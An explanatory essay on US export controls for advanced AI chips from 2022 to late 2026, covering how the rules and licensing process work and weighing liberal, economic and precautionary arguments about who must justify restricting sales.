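# Export controls on AI chips: is restricting the sale of AI products justified, and who must prove it?

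## What is being restricted and how the rules have changed since 2022

Export controls on AI chips bar companies from sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or customers without government permission. The United States introduced the first broad set in October 2022, targeting China, and has changed the rules repeatedly since. Governments have long controlled exports of weapons and the materials used to make them. AI chips are a more awkward case because most buyers want them for ordinary business, and because without the rules chip companies could choose their customers about as freely as companies that sell ordinary goods. In June 2026 the US government used the same power to restrict two AI models for about two and a half weeks.

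### Chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. GPUs were first built for drawing images, which requires doing the same small calculation for many pixels at once, and AI needs something very similar. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the work is mainly multiplying grids of numbers, which a GPU's many small cores do side by side, far more efficiently than a general-purpose processor can. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits dedicated to this job. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock.

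US rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.43 years, so a fixed legal limit on speed is soon outdated, and a chip that was at the frontier when officials set it is mid-range a few years later.

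Compute is the computing capacity available for training or running AI models. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to answer each request without changing them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the compute needed to run it grows with the number of users and the length of the work they ask for. A country short of chips might therefore manage to train a good model but struggle to offer it to many people. A developer can do either job without owning a chip, or even being in the same country as one, by renting a data centre's machines over the network, which the export debate calls remote access.

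Very few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia designs its own, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on production processes tailored to Nvidia's designs. The chips are already close to the largest size that the printing equipment can handle. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists what else the supply chain needs: design software, specialised chemicals, machines for etching and for printing patterns with ultraviolet light, stacks of very fast memory, and the packaging that joins the parts. Some of these steps depend on a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Software also ties customers to Nvidia, which has spent years building AI programming libraries for its own hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance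 gap without much weakening Nvidia's position. This concentration makes it easier for a government to keep chips from a rival, because there are few sellers to regulate and a newcomer would have to replace many suppliers at once.

AI chips are also "dual-use", meaning they have both commercial and military uses. The same processor can train a customer-service model or help simulate a missile in flight, and nothing about the hardware reveals which. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and applies these export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October 2022 rule, lists concerns about Chinese military planning, autonomous weapons systems, nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, and mass surveillance.

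### How an export control works

A US firm exporting AI servers first looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. Most American goods are not on the list and usually ship without a licence. Advanced AI chips have had their own entry, 3A090, since October 2022, and computers that contain them have another, 4A090. The firm then checks the destination, because an entry may require a licence for one country but not another. It also checks whether the end user, the organisation that will end up with the servers, is on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that the government considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Finally, it checks the end use. For instance, some items that could otherwise go to China without a licence need one if they are for a supercomputer there.

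If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the firm needs the government's permission for that particular export. BIS reviews the application under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, while case-by-case review has no stated leaning.

Before 2022 the US mostly restricted sales to named companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and other firms on the Entity List, and until mid-2020 BIS waived licences for dual-use sales to Chinese military firms if the stated use was civilian. Lists of named companies are easy to get around. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers. The October 2022 rule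 instead restricted chips by performance and destination country. BIS argued, most fully when explaining its controls on chipmaking equipment, that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which breaks down the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up. But chipmakers can design to a performance limit, and Nvidia and AMD both produced chips for China that fell just below it and were still useful for AI.

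The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control some chips that never enter the United States, such as those made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Shanghai. Under the rule, an item made abroad can be subject to US export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it, even if the item contains no American parts. Advanced chip factories generally use American tools, and designers use American software, so the rule covers TSMC's output and much else. It dates from 1959, according to Fox Business' *What is 'FDPR' and why is the US using it*, and drew little notice until 2020, when BIS applied it to factories that made chips for Huawei. In October 2022 BIS wrote two new versions, one for advanced computing chips and one for supercomputers, and widened an existing version for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

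US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's own country, known as a "deemed export". The rule exists because an engineer who has studied controlled drawings can take that knowledge home without shipping anything. BIS exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement for AI chips in 2022, so a company did not need a new licence under that requirement for each Chinese engineer on its American staff. The June 2026 order on AI models had no such exemption and covered the developer's own foreign employees.

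### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022.** BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips, and for computers containing them, bound for China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. The same rule restricted equipment for making advanced chips.
- **25 October 2023.** BIS published a tighter rule, in force from 17 November, which caught the chips Nvidia had designed to slip under the first limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate.
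- **December 2024.** BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI chip, and expanded the foreign direct product rule again.
- **15 January 2025.** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, and did so, the law firm Pillsbury notes, in a press release.
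- **April to August 2025.** BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip cut down to fit the earlier limits. In August it approved H20 sales after all, on terms that gave the US government a share of the proceeds.
- **15 January 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's much faster H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the loosening shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.
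- **31 May 2026.** BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.
- **12 June 2026.** The US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called it the first export control aimed at specific AI models; The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reported its end on 30 June.
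- **19 November 2026.** A new rule required licences for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it also added licence requirements for five more countries and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

The rules have mostly tightened since 2022, but 2025 and early 2026 do not fit that trend, and the changes listed are not one policy carried out in stages. The H20 went from being saleable without a licence, to needing one, to being approved for sale, all within one year and under the same administration.

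### Who wants what

Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese customers and has repeatedly redesigned products so that it could do so. American AI developers gain if Chinese competitors have less compute, but they also sell abroad, and since June 2026 they have known that export controls can apply to their own products.

The mission statement of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers both national security and "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", and a lost sale can serve national security while hurting that leadership. BIS does not always write its own rules. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release for the November rule, credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS gets most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed, and many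 members of Congress now think the bureau is too lenient. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a remote-access bill that has passed the House, as well as Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

Beijing wants to end its dependence on foreign chips, and since 2014 it has had a plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. It can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need, as it did in October 2025. After talks between the US and Chinese presidents, China suspended those limits and Washington suspended for a year a new rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, as the law firm Blank Rome describes in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. Allied governments have security interests similar to Washington's, but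 they also have their own exporters to protect. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to align their controls on chipmaking machines with the American ones, yet US partners were also among those who protested against the Diffusion Rule.

These parties disagree about what the controls achieve and how much anyone must establish before a control takes effect, and practice has varied a good deal. In October 2022 BIS published its reasons with the rule but invited comments only after the first parts were in force. Companies objected that officials should have consulted the industry more fully first, and one member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied in the 2023 rule that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The June 2026 order came with much less explanation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US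 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived in a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, without specific details of the security concern. Under a presumption of denial, the seller has to make the case for a sale.

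## Why sellers are presumed free to sell, and what can overcome that presumption

Most liberal philosophers would put the duty to justify a restriction on the government. Locke thought people naturally free to act "without asking leave", and John Stuart Mill wrote that the burden of proof lies "with those who are against liberty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) lists Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls among more recent thinkers who agree. Applied to commerce, this becomes a presumption of free sale, under which a business may sell its product unless someone shows good reason to stop it. But people support this presumption for different reasons (a person's liberty, the gains from trade, distrust of officials), and a fact that defeats one reason may not defeat the others.

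### Liberty, and whose liberty it is

Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), treated liberty as the norm and coercion as needing special justification. In the usual example, which comes from Benn, Alan is sitting on a public beach, splitting one pebble with another. He doesn't owe Betty a justification even if she demands one, but she owes him one if she handcuffs him to make him stop. His failure to justify splitting pebbles doesn't excuse her. The philosopher Gerald Gaus built on this example a general principle that people need a justification for interfering with someone, but not for merely acting.

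Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, reply that the example establishes almost nothing. Alan's freedom is the only thing at stake on Benn's beach, and whenever only one moral concern is relevant, there is trivially a presumption in its favour. This seems right, and it matters for chips because nobody thinks that freedom is the only thing at stake when a military rival buys a supercomputer. A contributor to Liberty Matters (2018), an online forum on liberal thought, similarly objects that peace mattered most to Hobbes, so obedience to the law was his default and liberty was whatever the law did not mention. Someone who puts national security first starts from roughly the same place, and needs an argument for presuming liberty instead.

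Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, disputed the presumption in *The presumption of freedom* (1983), but in *Overcriminalization* (2007) he defended a narrower claim, that a government needs a much better reason to punish people for doing something than to discourage them from doing it. His example was a law against eating doughnuts. The freedom to eat a doughnut matters very little, so a modest reason might justify discouraging it, but not punishing it. By that standard it is fairly easy to justify making a chip seller apply for a licence, and harder to justify the prison terms of up to 20 years that US law allows for wilfully exporting without one. Husak has also suggested, in a 2017 article that PhilArchive summarises, that the most promising defence of drug laws is to treat drug offences as "proxy crimes", which governments create to prevent more serious crimes. An unlicensed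 chip export is a proxy crime in much the same sense, because the chip harms nobody until someone uses it.

The encyclopedia entry *Liberty, Presumption of*, from a reference work on libertarianism, tries to justify the presumption without relying on any claim about how valuable liberty is. It argues that logic places the burden of proof on the challenger, because there is no limit to the possible objections to an act. However many objections the person who wants to act refutes, a challenger can always raise another, whereas the challenger needs to establish only one. Meany (2026), in *Liberty Does Not Require Permission*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, repeats the argument and compares refuting every possible objection to proving that the Easter Bunny does not exist.

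This is a good argument against demanding certainty from a seller, but a much weaker one against reasonable assurance. American drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they may sell it. They can do this without ruling out every conceivable harm because the regulator specifies which harms matter and what evidence is enough. A chip seller could likewise show who the buyer is and what the data centre is for.

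Mill would not have defended chip sales on the ground of the seller's liberty. Chapter 5 of his *On Liberty* (1859) calls trade "a social act" because anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests, so society may in principle regulate the sale. He supported free trade on a ground he thought equally solid, that goods are better and cheaper when producers can sell as they like and buyers can go elsewhere. In his view, wrongful restrictions on trade are wrong because they fail to produce the intended results. He made an exception for rules meant to make a commodity impossible or difficult to obtain, such as bans on alcohol, limits on the sale of poisons, and China's prohibition on importing opium. He wrote that these rules raise a question of the buyer's liberty, not the seller's.

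An export control on AI chips is a rule of this kind, so on Mill's view the person with a complaint about liberty is the Chinese customer. This is awkward for both sides, because Nvidia cannot easily make that complaint on its own behalf, and the US government does not usually think it owes foreign buyers a justification. Classical liberals would reject Mill's division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they regard making contracts and investing one's capital as part of personal freedom, while later "new" liberals strongly supported civil liberties but gave economic ones much less support. For a classical liberal, the shareholders and staff of a chip company lose some freedom when the government blocks a sale. For other liberals, the case for selling has to rest mainly on what the sale achieves.

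### The gains from trade, and Smith's exception

If seller and buyer both agree to a sale, each presumably expects to be better off, and a government that blocks the sale prevents that gain. An opinion article in The Washington Times in May 2026 applies this argument to chips and calls export controls "sanctions on ourselves", because American firms spend billions developing each generation of chips and need the largest possible market to recover that money. Unlike the appeal to liberty, this argument can be tested against evidence, and if a sale does more harm than good, the presumption fails in that case.

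Economists ordinarily count the buyer's gain as a point in favour of a sale, but when the buyer is a rival, that gain is what the government objects to. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a neighbour's wealth is dangerous in war and politics but advantageous in trade, and he accepted that defence could justify giving up some of the advantage. His example was the Navigation Acts, which reserved much of England's trade for its own ships and sailors. Smith conceded that these laws made the nation poorer, but they kept the navy supplied with seamen. He called them perhaps the wisest of England's commercial regulations, since defence "is of much more importance than opulence".

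Supporters of chip controls can draw on more in Smith than that one line. *Defence is of Much More Importance than Opulence* (Kurz, 2023) explains Smith's worry that commercial nations lose their martial spirit and become targets for poorer ones. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Militias, Standing Armies, and National Defense* adds that he considered defence the sovereign's first duty and thought it grew more expensive as a society advanced. But the same article notes that his chapter on defence does not deal with affluent nations that compete for hegemony or a balance of power, which fairly describes the United States and China.

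The Navigation Acts governed shipping and imports, and Smith was much less friendly to bans on exports. Britain then prohibited the export of stocking-knitting frames and tried to stop skilled workmen from practising their trades abroad, which makes these laws fairly close precedents for chip controls and the deemed-export rule. Smith thought they sacrificed the liberty of the subject to the "futile interests" of merchants and manufacturers who wanted to prosper by holding their neighbours back. He said a government could be pardoned for stopping a farmer's grain exports only in cases of "the most urgent necessity". So his exception covers a chip control that protects the country from attack, but probably not one that only holds back a competitor's industry. The BIS mission statement pairs national security with technology leadership, which leaves room for both kinds of control.

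### Distrust of officials

Someone who doubts everything above could still want sales to be free because they think officials are bad at choosing which ones to stop. One reason to think so is that officials may know too little. Fox News' *US-China trade*, an opinion piece from the time of President Trump's visit to China, objects that politicians and bureaucrats have decided they can manage the world semiconductor trade better than the market can. Mill worried more generally about abuse. He accepted that government may try to prevent crimes as well as punish them, but thought the power to prevent was far easier to abuse, because one can represent almost any legitimate freedom, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier.

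The other part is doubt about motives, which recent policy has given some support. *Export Controls: National Security Tool or Industrial Policy Lever?*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that the US has modified its chip controls partly to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and gain leverage in trade talks. The clearest case is the H200 chip. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes how a BIS rule allowed sales to China and a presidential proclamation the next day put a 25 percent import tariff on the chips, which together amounted to an export fee.

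But distrust of officials does not always favor selling. A government that collects a quarter of the revenue has a reason to approve sales it should refuse. One that wants leverage in trade talks has a reason to err in the other direction. Sellers have motives too, and they lack access to intelligence reports. Distrust of officials supports published criteria and outside review more clearly than any particular answer about China.

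### Who speaks first, who loses a tie, and how much evidence is enough

People who say that the government bears the burden of proof may mean that it must present its case first, that it loses if the evidence is balanced, or that it needs strong evidence and not just the better argument. Courts treat these as separate requirements. Civil claimants and criminal prosecutors both go first, and both lose if the evidence is balanced, but a claimant only has to show that his account is more likely than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An English defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then disprove it, so the defendant still wins on that point if the evidence is balanced.

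A company that wants an export licence must first apply for one, which takes time and money. The licensing policy, not the duty to apply, determines whether the company is refused when the evidence is inconclusive.

*The Power of Presumptions* (Barnett, 1994) shows how much the outcome of a dispute can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Since the 1930s, the US Supreme Court has presumed that facts exist to support any law on ordinary commercial transactions. A challenger has to rule out every rational basis for the law, and in 1993 the Court said that a legislature's choice could rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence". Barnett, a law professor who wants courts to presume liberty instead, complains that the Court's presumption made it pointless to investigate the facts. A chip seller therefore cannot expect a US judge to share the philosophers' presumption that sellers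 are free to sell.

Barnett reports the evidence scholar Dale Nance's principle that we should presume people have met their serious social obligations until sufficient evidence suggests otherwise. Under this principle, how much evidence is sufficient depends on how grave the accusation is and what will follow from accepting it. Meany similarly says that more severe government interference needs a stronger justification. So an official should need less evidence to hold up one shipment to one doubtful buyer than to close a whole country's market.

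The presumption is also different from a preference for the status quo. Another contributor to the Liberty Matters discussion points out that where a minimum wage already exists, doing nothing keeps the restriction. The same has been true of AI chips since October 2022, so a believer in free sale has to argue that the supporters of an existing control still owe reasons for it.

### Harm to third parties

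The most familiar reason for stopping a sale is that it harms someone other than the buyer and seller. Mill held that society has jurisdiction over conduct that damages other people's interests, but he did not think such harm was enough to justify interference. It means only that the question whether interference would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion".

 

*On Liberty* argues that harm to others can justify government interference but does not always do so. Mill held that society owes people no protection from losing a contest or a customer to a competitor, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. An American AI developer that loses business to a Chinese one with good chips has suffered this kind of loss, but a person attacked by an army using those chips has not. Keeping a technological lead is therefore a reason to refuse a sale only to the extent that losing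 the lead would make people less safe, as supporters of the controls believe it would.

Mill came closest to the problem of dual-use goods in his discussion of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he wrote, a government would be right to ban its manufacture and sale. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects these buyers too. He accepted warning labels but objected to requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, which would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He proposed instead that sellers keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. Buyers without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. These rules would make poisoners easier to trace with little inconvenience to honest customers.

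Like poisons, AI chips have both lawful and unlawful uses, and the seller can't tell at the time of sale which the buyer intends. Mill's register of poison sales works because the police can arrest the poisoner afterwards. No American court can try a foreign army for what it did with a data centre, so a record of chip sales deters much less. Its main use is to help the seller decide whom to refuse next time, after the buyer already has the first chips. This removes much of Mill's reason for thinking that a measure milder than a ban would be enough, though it doesn't show that a ban is right.

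### Complicity

A seller may also do wrong by taking part in what the buyer does. Christensen (2015) makes this argument about the arms trade in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*. Weapons have a legitimate function because states need them to protect their citizens, and the benefits of competition create a presumption against shutting private firms out of the market. But a state that arms a regime which kills its own people or attacks other countries facilitates those crimes and becomes complicit in them. It must not sell to such a regime or allow its companies to do so.

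The burden of proof shifts to anyone who defends arming an oppressive regime on the grounds that the sale will make the seller's own citizens safer. Christensen argues that they must show that the extra safety will come about, that the citizens are entitled to it, and that no acceptable alternative would provide it. The second condition is the least obvious, but people are not entitled to every increase in safety. For example, a wealthy mother in a safe neighbourhood who has locked the doors and set the alarm does not owe her child a security guard as well, even if a guard would make the child slightly safer.

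Some arguments for selling chips have the form that Christensen distrusts. Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought the US would forfeit the AI race unless its chipmakers could sell more abroad, with security requirements attached. If complicity is a real concern with a particular buyer, it is not enough for Sacks to say that the sale might help the US in that race.

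For most buyers, though, the comparison with arms is loose. People buy weapons because weapons can injure, but most people who buy AI chips have no such purpose. Complicity is therefore a strong reason to refuse to sell to a police bureau that tracks dissidents, but a weak reason to refuse a games company. Justifying a control on a whole country requires the further claim that sellers cannot tell these kinds of buyers apart, which BIS's argument about military-civil fusion provides. Even a bad government may have legitimate uses for what it buys. Christensen (2019), in *Arming the Outlaws*, considers the argument that outlaw states have legitimate security interests, and that weapons which help them resist aggressors can benefit their citizens.

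Sellers often say that the buyer would have found another supplier anyway, a defence that Christensen takes up in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*. If that is true, refusing to sell prevents little harm, but the seller can still be complicit. A locksmith who knowingly opens a door for a burglar is not innocent just because the burglar could have hired another locksmith. Someone can therefore oppose a sale on grounds of complicity even if they accept that refusing will achieve nothing.

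### Supplying a rival

A blunter argument is that no company has a right to supply its country's rival. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee that selling advanced chips to China is like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race," according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

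Even if Alperovitch is correct that Nvidia has no right to sell, the gains from trade and the doubts about officials remain, because neither depends on such a right. His argument would also justify stopping sales of soybeans, which American farmers sell to China and which feed soldiers. Countries at war do cut off nearly all trade with each other, but not every rival is an enemy, and hardly anyone in Washington proposes to stop all trade with China. Anyone who wants to stop sales of chips but not soybeans has to explain how they differ, and the answer will be about how likely chips are to contribute to some serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Alperovitch's comparison, if one accepts it, does establish that the buyer's gain should no longer count in favour of the sale.

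### Precaution

The opposite default is precaution, which would stop a sale unless someone shows that it is safe. The idea is best known from environmental policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992 said only that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

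William Reinsch, a former official who took part in debates over export controls, describes in CSIS's *Export Controls: The Perennial Debate Continues* how they descend into "the world of 'could'". One side says that a sale could lead to a national security problem. The other says that the probability is close to zero. Because it is not zero, the people who favour selling often lose. The encyclopedia entry's point about numberless objections applies here, because if a merely possible harm is enough to stop a sale, no seller can win.

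In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to a principle that forbids every risky course. Inaction and regulation also carry risks, so the principle would forbid them too. Refusing to sell chips is also risky. Reinsch, who thinks the US has mostly struck the right balance, warns that overcontrol deprives American firms of the revenue they need for new technology. He also recalls that in the late 1990s, supporters of encryption exports argued that if countries were determined to buy encryption, it was better that they buy it from Americans.

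A more careful version of the precautionary principle avoids this objection. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits it to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and playing safe means giving up little that people care about. In those cases, one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Supporters of chip controls can make a decent case for the first two conditions. The third is harder to establish, because the losses from refusing to sell are a main point of dispute, and some opponents think refusal has a terrible worst case of its own.

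### A rule for weighing refusal

Both defaults need a rule for how much harm justifies how much interference. Feinberg argued that the graver a harm is, the less likely it has to be before a government may act, and that governments should tolerate more risk from useful conduct. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula: an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. For a ban on chip sales, the formula must also account for the chance that the ban fails.

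Let p be the probability that the sale leads to the harm, H the size of the harm, e the share of it that refusal averts, and C the cost of refusal. If the sale goes ahead, the expected loss is p × H. If the government refuses it, the part of the harm that refusal fails to avert remains, which is (1 − e) × p × H, and the country also pays C. Refusal is the better choice when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

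p × e × H > C

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is nine times as bad as the cost of refusal (H = 9, C = 1). If refusal averts all of the harm, it is worthwhile once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. If smuggling, renting and other suppliers leave refusal only 30% effective (e = 0.3), p has to exceed 1/2.7, or about 37%. If e is below 0.11, even a certain harm would not justify refusal, because refusal would avert too little of it.

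A presumption of free sale multiplies the cost of refusal, C, by a factor k greater than 1, whereas a precautionary approach uses a k below 1. Refusal is justified only if p × e × H > k × C. With k = 2, the harm that refusal averts must be worth more than twice what refusal costs, so all the thresholds are double what they would be without the presumption.

| Starting point | Needed p if e = 1 | Needed p if e = 0.3 | Refusal never worthwhile if e is below |
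|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution, k = 0.5 | 6% | 19% | 0.06 |
| No presumption, k = 1 | 11% | 37% | 0.11 |
| Free sale, k = 2 | 22% | 74% | 0.22 |

If the presumption only breaks ties, k is barely above 1, and if it takes strong evidence to overcome, k is larger. The formula does not include who has to speak first. Doubling k has the same effect as halving e, the effectiveness of refusal, so two people can seem to disagree about the freedom of commerce when one of them just thinks smugglers are better at evading the controls. The presumption matters most when the stakes are moderate. If H is 1,000 instead of 9 and refusal is 30% effective, the threshold is about 0.3% with no presumption and 0.7% with k = 2, a difference that will hardly matter to someone who believes the stakes are that high.

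If refusal pushes China to build its own chips, an analyst can record this as a lower e, since the harm would happen anyway, or as a higher C, but should not count it twice. If refusal makes the harm more likely than the sale would, e is negative and selling is the better choice at any p. Sunstein's objection also applies here. C includes the security risks of refusing as well as lost revenue, so a k of 0.5, though meant to be precautionary, discounts those risks by half.

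The rule does not account for rights. It would let a large enough profit outweigh a seller's part in repression, and someone who thinks complicity is wrong in itself will want to decide whether the sale is complicit before doing any multiplication. The rule also adds up costs and harms regardless of who bears them, although shareholders, foreign customers and the people whom a weapon might kill are very different groups. Some harms, such as a lost war or a population under constant surveillance, cannot sensibly be priced, so a number for H that includes them mostly reflects how bad the person who chose it thinks they are.

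The most serious problem is that nobody knows p. There is no long record of chip sales to a rival AI power from which to calculate a frequency, and informed people could defend 5% or 50%. If refusal is 30% effective, the threshold of 37% falls inside that range, so we can't use the rule to decide whether refusal is justified. But if refusal were only 10% effective, it would fail the test even at a p of 100%, so nobody would need to estimate p.

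## How a licence decision assigns the burden of proof

If nobody knows how likely a chip sale is to lead to harm, the side that bears the burden of proof will often lose. US export law puts that burden on different sides at different stages. Congress told the government to have good reasons before it uses a control. But once BIS has controlled a product, a company that wants to sell it usually has to show why BIS should approve the sale.

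### What the statute asks of the government

ECRA opens with a statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811). Under it, officials may restrict exports "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" for two purposes. The first is to control items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The second is to further US foreign policy or meet international obligations.

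The rest of the statement includes aims that can conflict. Congress listed military superiority and human rights among the purposes of controls, but also declared that national security requires American firms to be competitive in global markets, and that officials must keep evaluating how controls affect that competitiveness. It added that controls generally work less well when the US alone applies them to items widely available abroad. The last paragraph lets the government use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Taken literally, "all" would rule out nearly every control, since few could serve human rights, NATO cooperation and American competitiveness at once. Congress more likely meant that officials may not use the power for purposes outside the list.

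The two "only" clauses come almost word for word from the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, most of which ECRA repealed. In the older act, Congress went further and wrote, under the heading "Right of export", that "No authority or permission to export may be required under this Act" except to carry out the act's declared policies. One of those policies was that officials should control exports only if the controls were necessary to fundamental objectives, would "clearly further" them, and met basic standards of due process. This is fairly close to a presumption of free sale. ECRA's policy statement contains no right of export, though its last paragraph limits the government in a similar way.

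The 1979 act also had a stronger rule about foreign suppliers. If officials determined that a country could get enough comparable goods elsewhere to make the licence requirement ineffective, they had to drop the requirement, unless the President determined that dropping it would harm national security. In that case they had to publish the basis for keeping the control and an estimate of its economic impact. If that rule still applied, a chipmaker could cite the quality of Huawei's chips to argue against a licence requirement.

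Congress gave exporters a right to export in the 1979 act, but it also told the officials who wrote the regulations to consider how hard it is to stop a threatening country from diverting technology to military use. It forbade them to assume that effective safeguards were possible. This meant that officials had to doubt exporters' assurances about the buyer.

ECRA's policy statement is hard to enforce because Congress exempted decisions under the act from most court review. An exporter who thinks BIS skipped the "full consideration" will struggle to get a judge to rule on the complaint.

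### From application to decision

The exporter first decides whether its product needs a licence, and takes the legal risk if it gets this wrong. It can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a formal classification, which takes up to 14 days, or an advisory opinion, which takes up to 30. If it needs a licence, BIS's regulations say its application must include "all relevant facts" and the required documents. In *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of those regulations on how applications are handled, BIS says it will consider the reliability of every party to the deal and any available intelligence, which the applicant may never see. If the applicant has concealed or falsified a material fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it.

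BIS has nine days from registering an application to approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, ask for more information, return it because no licence is needed, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy do most of the outside review. Defense and State have the most direct interest in AI chips, which BIS controls partly on grounds of "regional stability".

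Each department then has 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that wants to refuse a licence must give reasons and cite a legal basis in both the statute and the regulations. If it doesn't do so in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. Inside the government, the burden of proof therefore falls on the official who wants to stop the sale, even when the applicant faces a presumption of denial.

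If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes by majority. A department can then appeal to a review board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. If nobody appeals in time, the decision stands, which favours the side that prevailed at the previous stage.

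The law firm Kelley Drye (2024) reports a House committee's concern that the Commerce Department both chairs the Operating Committee and sits on it as a member, and too often overrides the other departments. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) wanted licensing officials to stop seeing themselves as "the voice of business" and to be more willing to refuse licences.

BIS must settle every application or send it to the President within 90 days, but this limit excludes time spent waiting for the applicant's answers, checking the buyer abroad or seeking assurances from a foreign government. If that government blocks a check, BIS takes the failure into account. Shepardson reported for Reuters that applications involving China took about 77 days on average in the 2022 budget year, compared with about 40 for all applications.

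Before BIS refuses a licence, it must tell the applicant the legal basis, any changes that might lead it to reconsider, and, as far as national security permits, the specific considerations behind the decision. The applicant has 20 days to respond. If BIS does not change its mind by the 45th day, the refusal becomes final, and the applicant has another 45 days to appeal administratively. BIS can also return an application without action, which is not a refusal but still leaves the seller without a licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) lists the possible reasons for a return, such as missing documents or an applicant who cannot be reached.

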